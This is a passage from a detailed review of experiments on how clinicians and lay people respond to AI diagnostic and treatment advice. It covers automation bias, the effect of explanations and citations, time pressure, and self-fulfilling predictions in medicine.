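Physicians also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. In the simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Some of those stops might be reasonable, since a dose can be safe without being the best choice, but a hospital would have to decide how many interruptions it could tolerate.

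### What explanations and a nurse's prompting changed

The recommendations in the simulation came with four kinds of explanation, including the predicted effect on mortality and the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. In theory, a physician who doubts a recommendation can examine the reasons and find the fault. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used glasses that recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant in this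 small sample.

Physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more either. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose from what they already knew about the patient, without investigating how the system had reached it. Because every physician saw the explanations, the simulation cannot show whether they changed how often physicians stopped the advice from being followed. Explanations may work differently when clinicians can check them against an image, as in skin diagnosis.

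In both intensive care studies, doctors' opinions of the explanations were a poor predictor of how they used them. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. In the simulation, physicians' ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Hospitals that choose a display by asking clinicians which one they find helpful may therefore learn little about whether it helps clinicians catch errors.

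The nurse's prompting changed the decisions of only two of the 38 physicians. Each physician faced two unsafe cases. In one of them, after the physician had said whether to stop the recommendation, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their mind. The two who changed their decisions, both junior, had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation but agreed to let it proceed.

Two reversals out of 38 are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The test was also mild, because the physicians had already committed themselves and the nurse urging them to reconsider was someone they had no duty to obey. Hart, by contrast, had to refuse a charge nurse. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits and limits, and on legal responsibility, might have prevented the two reversals, but they did not test one.

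### Pathologists working against a countdown

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are cancerous. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% of them to be cancerous. If the true share is lower and the pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share in 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. They worked alone in the first round, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

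The AI's help improved accuracy overall. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when Rosbach and colleagues looked only at which side of the 25% line each estimate fell on, they found that the experts had switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

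Those 38 cases account for the 7% automation bias rate that the paper reports. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. However, the rate understates the risk in a disagreement because its denominator is all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. When an initially correct expert faced a wrong AI, the expert must have given way in more than 7% of cases.

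Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 occurring with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were so few cases, and the errors varied so much, that this difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that experts anchored more strongly on the AI's number when they faced a countdown. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate test of each expert's average reliance on the AI also showed a significant increase with the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

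The two-week gap makes these weights hard to interpret. If a sample contains 40% tumour cells and the AI says 40%, an expert who first guessed 20% might well say 30% on a fresh look without seeing the AI's answer, and the formula would still give the AI a weight of 0.5. No group in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how much of the apparent anchoring, or how many of the 38 reversals, came from ordinary inconsistency. A countdown probably also makes people less consistent, which could raise the AI's apparent weight even if they didn't defer to it more. This problem affects the GPs' results less, because they answered again straight away with their first estimate in view.

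The same caution applies to another of the paper's results. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have partly recognised poor advice but still given it some weight. However, some of the difference would appear anyway, because experts who reconsider a bad first estimate tend to move towards the truth, and therefore towards an accurate AI estimate.

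Earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. A ten-second timer also only imperfectly reproduces the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

### Does extreme advice silence or alert?

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) also found that clinicians tended to change their doses by more when the AI's recommendation was further from their own. Clinicians decided how to adjust radiotherapy doses partway through treatment, before and after seeing the recommendation. They changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, and the size of the change correlated with the size of the disagreement (0.53 for lung, 0.60 for liver). The study covered only 72 decisions for each cancer, and two of the nine clinicians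 who judged the lung cases never changed a dose.

Advice may influence people even when they doubt it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, participants whose initial rankings differed more from the AI's moved further towards the AI's ranking (a correlation of 0.40), though they also tended to judge it as less right (−0.23).

Intensive care physicians may have stopped most of the extreme doses because they could judge what each dose would do to the patient. A GP who is unsure of her own estimate of 10% has no similar reason to find 40% absurd. Extreme advice seems to alert clinicians when they can see the harm it would cause, but to sway them when they have only an uncertain estimate of their own. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the size of the algorithm's error while recording whether anyone objected.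 If it is right, clinicians are most likely to accept moderate errors, which are large enough to change a treatment but too small to look dangerous.

Some physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues also reconsidered their decisions. One explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Across 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in hard cases, where reasonable treatments varied widely.

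When an AI system is accurate, clinicians who reject its diagnosis are often wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) covers 499 assessments in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these assessments and were right in 96% of those cases, compared with 32% of the cases where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of their disagreements, more often than residents did, but only 11 of their 26 rejections led to a correct diagnosis.

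Advice close to a clinician's own estimate may discourage questions more than advice that differs sharply from it. Pálfi and colleagues asked the GPs for a range that they were almost certain contained their estimate. After seeing QCancer's figure, the GPs narrowed this range in 41% of cases and widened it in 17%. They narrowed it most when the figure was close to their own. Some added confidence is reasonable when two estimates agree, but less so when both are based on the same few facts.

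## Explanations and citations beside the advice: two experiments in skin diagnosis

Reasons shown beside a diagnosis can help a user catch a mistake, but a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis may remove a doubt the user would have had after seeing the diagnosis alone. The intensive care simulation could not separate these effects, because every physician in it saw the explanations. Two experiments in skin diagnosis come closer to separating them. One randomly varied the explanation shown with a diagnosis, and the other recorded what physicians thought of the passages an AI system cited for its answers.

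### One diagnosis, four displays

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). They collected the data in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The AI was an image classifier the researchers had trained. Every participant saw ten images it had classified correctly and two it had got wrong.

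Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The simplest showed only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. The other three added an explanation of the diagnosis, which was a heat map of the areas that most influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few lines of text. The text came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images and is now several generations old.

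A classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V explained it. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that answer. They instructed it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else. The resulting explanations confidently supported whichever diagnosis the classifier had produced and left no room for doubt or disagreement. Because such explanations contain little information about whether a diagnosis is right, people who rely on them more will do so for right and wrong diagnoses alike.

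### Lay people followed the explained advice more closely

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

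The LLM text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in the table. Compared with the plain display, however, the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11) could each be due to chance. Only the difference between the two was significant (p = 0.03). The text made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, as one would expect if they followed the AI more closely in both cases.

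The text improved accuracy on average. It added 4.8 points to the plain display's gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to its loss when the AI was wrong. If those rates held for other systems, the text would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose to include the text, even though that display made the AI's errors hardest to catch.

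Average accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight. Across all four displays, the AI's help improved accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain is indistinguishable from zero. The help mostly reduced how often people mistook harmless moles for cancer.

Xu and colleagues found that when the text misled people, it rarely described signs of disease that were absent. More often it described signs that were only partly present or hard to see. One photograph showed an unusual but benign mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half did not match the other. Participants had just learned to treat asymmetry as a warning sign, so the explanation relied on the same criterion they would have used to check it.

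Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor LLM explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, the LLM text weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. This matters because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to seek a second opinion.

Some of this may be due to tone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound confident, and they did not test a hedged version. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge made lay people agree with medical answers less often. Text that listed the evidence for both diagnoses might also have had a different effect.

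Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Xu's department, warns that patients may arrive at an appointment convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to diagnose the problem and talk the patient out of the AI's answer. If so, strong advice from an algorithm could make patients challenge their doctors more and the algorithm less. The experiment did not follow anyone to an appointment, but the drop in compliance among chatbot users at the Chinese hospital is consistent with this idea.

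### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph without patient history and typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. The images covered 34 conditions, but most showed one of four, including eczema and Lyme disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of images, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. The share of images for which at least one of their three diagnoses was correct rose more, from 16.1% to about 60%. Many physicians evidently added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first, a partial acceptance that a yes-or-no question about melanoma doesn't allow.

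When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. Lead author Orson Xu gives a possible reason in Zewe's MIT article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. He says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and can check the explanation against her training, whereas a lay person may use it to form an opinion.

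This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. A group that is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points. If the physicians were equally accurate on the images that the AI got wrong, all 153 together had only about 44 correct answers to lose, and about half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving any of their own. Accuracy also misses most of the ways wrong advice could have influenced them. A physician who first typed "psoriasis" and then adopted the AI's wrong answer of "Lyme disease" would have gone from one wrong diagnosis to another, with no change in accuracy.

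The comparison between displays is just as uncertain. When the AI was wrong, the LLM text had an estimated advantage of 2.8 points over the plain display, with an interval from −9.3 to 14.9. That interval is 24.2 points wide, which is more than the physicians' performance could have fallen.

Zewe also reports that clinicians performed best with the AI's diagnosis alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with the LLM text, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant.

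One result suggests that the text helped physicians judge their own answers. Among those who saw it, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the improvement persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient or call a dermatologist, even if her diagnosis is no better. The groups were small and the researchers ran many comparisons, so this result needs repeating. The physicians also said whether they would refer the patient or order a biopsy, which is close to a direct measure of challenge, but the published analysis concentrates on diagnoses and confidence.

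### Who counted as deferential, and did order matter?

To study individual differences, Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered incorrectly on every image that the AI got wrong.

The label "deferential" is reasonable for lay people, because someone who ignored the AI and was right 69.7% of the time would have about a 9% chance of getting both of those images wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would see two or three such images and have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong. Both figures assume that these images were no harder than the rest. Many physicians could therefore be labeled deferential even if they ignored the AI.

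The same problem affects the comparison with the 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease were also less deferential, but they would get more of these images right whether or not they were good at resisting bad advice. For similar reasons, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's answers.

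Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first groups, participants answered alone, then saw the output and answered again. In the AI-first groups, they saw the output with the image, answered, and then reconsidered after the output disappeared. According to the study's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer to the AI in that order.

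The most striking evidence for this claim is that, among physicians who saw LLM text, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the difference amounts to three or four physicians. After adjustment, it shrank to 12.1 points, with an interval from 4.4 points lower to 28.6 points higher.

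| Display | AI-first minus human-first, lay people | AI-first minus human-first, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +9.7 (p = 0.096) | −0.2 (p = 0.98) |
| Heat map | +9.9 (p = 0.084) | +9.9 (p = 0.20) |
| Similar images | +9.8 (p = 0.067) | +9.0 (p = 0.41) |
| LLM text | +7.4 (p = 0.17) | +12.1 (p = 0.15) |

None of the eight differences in the share of deferential participants is significant. The lay results are still worth taking seriously, because four separate groups all showed increases of 7 to 10 points, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The physicians' results are less consistent and depend on a label that fits physicians badly.

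Order also made no detectable difference to final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians. Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. That may well be good practice, and other trials have tested it more directly, but this experiment provides only suggestive evidence for lay people and very little for physicians.

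### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

An explanation of an image refers to things the reader can see, whereas a citation draws its authority from a guideline or textbook outside the case. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use citations when deciding whether to change their minds in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

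The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it used. In this study it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. They could then keep or change their own answer.

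Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

Chanda and colleagues then applied Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of reliance and split the results by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
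|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The bottom row shows that physicians took most of the good advice and resisted most of the bad. The rows above it show that both depended heavily on whether the cited passages seemed to support CORA's answer. When physicians were right but thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases.

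Apparent support was a useful but unreliable clue to whether CORA was right. Judging from the published counts, physicians saw at least one supportive passage in about 81% of the decisions where CORA was right and in half (46 of 92) of those where it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A reader who recognises the topic may take the passage as proof.

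The 92% is less impressive than it looks because physicians were reluctant to change their answers at all when no passage seemed supportive, and they also turned down 33 of 50 correct suggestions. In those disagreements CORA was right twice as often as the physician, so unconvincing citations were a poor reason to ignore it. CORA's accuracy across these decisions was 87.5%, so physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer, although they would have lost all 31 correct answers that they kept when CORA disagreed.

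In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong. None of these ended with a correct answer, even though the physician had just read the cited passages and rated each of them. Physicians judged a passage supportive in about half of these cases too. RAIR and RSR leave such cases out, so they would not reveal that reading the evidence had failed to rescue anyone. (Six of the 23 abandoned correct answers don't fit the story of bad advice either. CORA had given the same correct answer, and the physician changed to a wrong one anyway.)

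### Did the citations cause the deference?

The difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a sample. But Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers had convincing citations. Each physician rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Uncertainty could also explain both judgements, since a physician who had guessed would be more willing to see support for another answer and to switch to it. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, but people may not be able to do that.

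The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. It cannot show whether citations made physicians more deferential overall, or how much of the 11.8-point improvement came just from thinking about the question again.

Earlier experiments that Chanda and colleagues describe make a causal effect more believable. In one, lay people reported more trust in an AI's answers when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. In another, radiologists who saw heat maps accepted the AI's diagnoses faster, whether or not the diagnoses were correct. Chanda and colleagues propose a direct test that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match their topic, or contradict them, and would include answers without passages.

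Hospital software would differ from CORA in ways that could lessen or worsen the problem. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a respected name might make a passage more persuasive. They also made physicians rate each passage before changing an answer, whereas a busy clinician may open none of the citations. They suggest, among other safeguards, an explicit check before a clinician revises an answer, but their participants had already done something similar, and it did not prevent the 15 reversals. A more promising suggestion is for the system to distinguish passages that establish its answer from those only on the same subject.

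### Why experts looked resilient in one study and not in the other

Wrong advice did not change the accuracy of the primary care physicians in the first experiment, but the dermatology physicians in the second gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. If expertise alone protected people from wrong advice, the dermatology physicians, who knew more about skin disease, should have been less affected than the primary care physicians.

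Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. The published counts can be used to put the second experiment's results in the same form as the first's. When CORA was right, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, a gain of 16 points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%, a loss of 18 points. Lay people's results with LLM text were similar, with a gain of 13.4 points and a loss of 21.1. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but bad advice clearly made these specialists less accurate. Their accuracy had more room to fall than that of the primary care physicians, who had few correct answers to begin with.

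The answer format probably contributed as well. A multiple-choice question lists the AI's wrong answer among a few plausible options, and choosing it means giving up one's own answer. In the first experiment, a physician could keep her own diagnosis first and list the AI's second.

The reasons also differed in how easily physicians could check them. When GPT-4V's text mentioned a scaly border, the physician could check the photograph for one. CORA's passages stated facts about diseases and treatments that a physician might not know, so she could judge whether they seemed relevant but not always whether they were decisive. This could explain why reasons that physicians can verify do less harm, though neither experiment compared the two kinds of reason directly.

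The two studies are therefore compatible. The 23 of 25 result suggests that experts can resist a wrong answer when they have a firm view and see nothing in the evidence that contradicts it. The first experiment included too few such cases to show how often physicians resist wrong answers.

### Showing the AI's searches and tools

Newer "agentic" systems use external tools as they work, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and may show the user each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this helps physicians trust the right answers. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases that combined text with medical images. They ranked answers from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt each one. The answers date from June 2025, and stronger models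 have since replaced all three systems.

One case shows how a citation can help. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heart rhythm. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it searched for guidance on adenosine in asthma, found that the drug could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could see both the search and the guideline behind the change.

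Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first. By that measure, physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from the model with tools and 27.4% of those from the model without them. They failed to trust 4.6% of the correct answers from the model with tools and 52.9% of those from the model without. Yan and colleagues report that tools significantly reduced the two kinds of error combined. Correct answers that physicians didn't trust fell from 37 to 5, and wrong answers that they trusted fell from 67 to 49. But the model with tools also gave fewer wrong answers. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference between 23.9% and 27.4%, so there is no good evidence that visible tools helped physicians reject wrong answers.

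Even the reduction in distrust is hard to interpret, because physicians could rank only one answer first in each case. If both versions of o3 were correct and the physician preferred the one with tools, the other counted as distrusted. If all three answers were wrong, one still counted as trusted. The rankings also record which answer physicians would prefer to adopt, not what they would do with a single answer while seeing a patient.

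The physicians' opinions of the reasoning are more informative. The physicians preferred the reasoning of the model with tools in 265 cases, in 119 of them mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. They rejected it in the other 50, most often because the reasoning was circular or the model misapplied the evidence it had found. These objections were usually sound, since the published counts imply that at least 44 of the 50 cases ended in a wrong answer.

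But the model with tools answered only 34.9% of cases correctly, so it was wrong in about 205. The physicians must therefore have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 of those cases. They could recognise bad reasoning when it was repetitive or visibly misused a source, but most of the reasoning behind the wrong answers did not look bad to them.

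## Labels for and against treatment: physicians who did not learn from outcomes

A physician who finds no fault with an algorithm's reasoning may still notice, after enough patients, that its predictions don't come true. Participants in the experiments on doses and diagnoses mostly judged each case once, so they could not learn this way. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI system whose labels were worthless and showed them the outcome of every treatment decision.

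### Sixty patients with an invented disease

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 physicians, with an average of 13 years' experience, and the second had 118, with an average of 11. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients and knew nothing about them except the AI's label, which marked 30 as likely to respond well to the drug and 30 as likely to respond poorly. For each one, they decided whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered, before seeing the next. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

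The labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
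|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (drug works) | Good responder | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 (drug works) | Poor responder | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (drug useless) | Good responder | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 (drug useless) | Poor responder | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's labels 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who trusted the AI more to follow it more closely, but found no significant evidence of this. Physicians' opinions also predicted their behaviour poorly in the intensive care studies.

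Descriptive flags had little influence on decisions in the mental health emergency experiment, but these labels, which were also descriptive, changed treatment rates by 34 and 42 percentage points. This is probably because physicians had no other information about each patient, and because a label about response to a drug is close to advice about whether to give it.

### How a wrong label hides its own error

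In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. The average treatment rates imply these recovery rates:

$$\text{Good responders: } 0.893 \times 70\% + 0.107 \times 20\% \approx 65\%$$

$$\text{Poor responders: } 0.557 \times 70\% + 0.443 \times 20\% \approx 48\%$$

A physician who only watched who got better would have seen about 19 of 30 supposed good responders recover, and 14 of 30 supposed poor responders. But she had given the drug to ten fewer patients in the second group. Because the drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, that difference in treatment accounts for all five fewer recoveries.

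To find the error, she needed to compare patients who had received the same treatment. The table gives the average numbers for one physician.

| AI's label | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good responder | 26.8 | 18.8 (70%) | 3.2 | 0.6 (20%) |
| Poor responder | 16.7 | 11.7 (70%) | 13.3 | 2.7 (20%) |

Treated patients did equally well under both labels, and the average physician treated enough of them to notice this. However, it would have been hard for her to keep tallies of outcomes under each label in her head over 60 patients. Software could display these tallies, but Vinas and colleagues did not test whether that would help.

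The physicians' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for supposed poor responders but too high for supposed good responders. They had left only about three of the supposed good responders untreated, so they had little idea how many would have recovered anyway. Their rating of 69.5 for these patients is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, as one would expect if they ignored recovery without the drug.

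Unequal treatment can't be the whole explanation, because it made no difference to recovery in the second experiment. About 70% of patients recovered under each label, yet the ratings differed by 20 points. Physicians may have remembered the cases in which they gave the drug and the patient recovered, of which there were about 16 among supposed good responders and 8 among supposed poor responders. They may instead have believed the label.

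An earlier experiment with 99 lay people suggests that unequal treatment and belief in the label both affect how effective people think a drug is. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, used the same task and an effective drug, but did not attribute the labels to AI. They told some participants that they had plenty of money for the drug and others that money was tight. Participants with plenty of money treated both groups at similar rates but still rated the drug as more effective for the supposed good responders. Those with a tight budget gave fewer doses to the supposed poor responders and rated the drug as less effective for them than the other participants did. Because the budgets were assigned at random, this is good evidence that withholding a drug can lower people's opinion of it.

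### Why a label against treatment is harder to refute

Evidence against a "poor responder" label comes from patients who have that label, get the drug and recover because of it. Each time a physician follows the label and withholds the drug, she loses a chance to see such a recovery. If she followed the labels strictly in the first experiment, she would treat all 30 supposed good responders and see 21 recover, and she would leave the 30 supposed poor responders untreated and see 6 recover. The labels would look excellent, and she would have no treated patients in the second group to test them against.

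A wrong label in favour of treatment is easier to refute, at least when few patients recover on their own, because physicians who follow it give the drug and see it fail. The failure is much less obvious when most patients recover anyway. In the second experiment, 70% of patients healed, which made the useless drug look effective. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) wrongly reports that doctors missed evidence that their patients had not healed.

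Withholding treatment can also provide evidence about whether a drug works at all. In the second experiment, the average physician left 19 supposed poor responders untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. That should have raised doubts about the drug, but physicians still gave it an average rating of 47.2 for this group. Physicians who gave the drug to more of these patients also tended to rate it higher (a correlation of 0.57). Treating more patients may have made the drug look better, or physicians who already believed in it may have used it more. In either case, physicians who departed from the label more often did not judge the drug more accurately. An accurate judgment also required comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

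Hospitals that monitor an algorithm's accuracy can be misled in the same way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that starts giving palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner as a result, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate than before.

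Suppose, for example, that a hospital gives the drug from the first experiment to 60 patients, and 42 recover. It then starts strictly following the worthless labels, and only 27 of the next 60 similar patients recover. A common measure of a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who recovered had a better prediction than one who did not, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The labels' AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.75, while 15 fewer patients recover.

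A useful model can appear to become less accurate once a hospital starts using it. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and treatment prevents many of the attacks, fewer of its predictions come true. Its accuracy while in use is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps patients, unless the hospital also knows how the model changed treatment.

### Bias or reasonable deference?

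Vinas and colleagues accept that their physicians may have been deferring sensibly. The disease was invented, so they couldn't draw on their own knowledge, and they had no patient history to check the label against. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. A physician who assumed the labels came from research on thousands of patients would have had good reason to give them more weight than her own experience with 60.

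That argument could justify the difference between the ratings for the two groups of patients, but it does not explain why physicians thought a useless drug worked. They had been told in the instructions that its effectiveness was unproven, and the AI's labels provided no evidence that it worked in general. But the AI may not have caused that mistake. In earlier research, people often overrated useless treatments when most patients recovered anyway, and these experiments had no group of physicians who rated the drug without labels. Only the difference between the two groups of patients can be attributed to the labels. The experiments also did not compare the AI's labels with a human colleague's, and lay people were influenced by labels that were not attributed to AI.

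The physicians reported their own profession, though Vinas and colleagues used Prolific's filter and then asked about it again. A bigger limitation is that the physicians had few ways to object. They could treat a patient despite an unfavourable label, and many did, but they couldn't ask how the AI had produced the label, order a test or consult a colleague. The experiments show that outcomes alone may not prompt physicians to doubt a wrong label, but didn't measure how often a doctor with a real patient and a full medical record would miss the error.

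### When a prediction leads to the death it predicted

A prediction that a patient in a coma will recover poorly can lead doctors and family to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the prediction appears correct even if the patient would have recovered. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that mistaken optimism is much easier to see, because treatment continues and the family and staff see the patient do badly. Doctors who regularly see only the harm from false optimism may gradually become too pessimistic.

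Doctors worried about self-fulfilling prognoses long before modern AI. Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, examined 87 patients with bleeding in the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Once a statistical model of outcomes included withdrawal, the other variables no longer predicted them. This suggests that withdrawal strongly influenced who died, but doctors also tend to withdraw support from the patients who are most likely to die anyway.

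To estimate how many patients might have recovered, researchers need similar patients whose doctors continued treatment. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) drew them from groups of cardiac arrest patients in South Korea and Italy whose doctors rarely or never withdrew life support. It compared them with 497 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because they expected poor neurological recovery.

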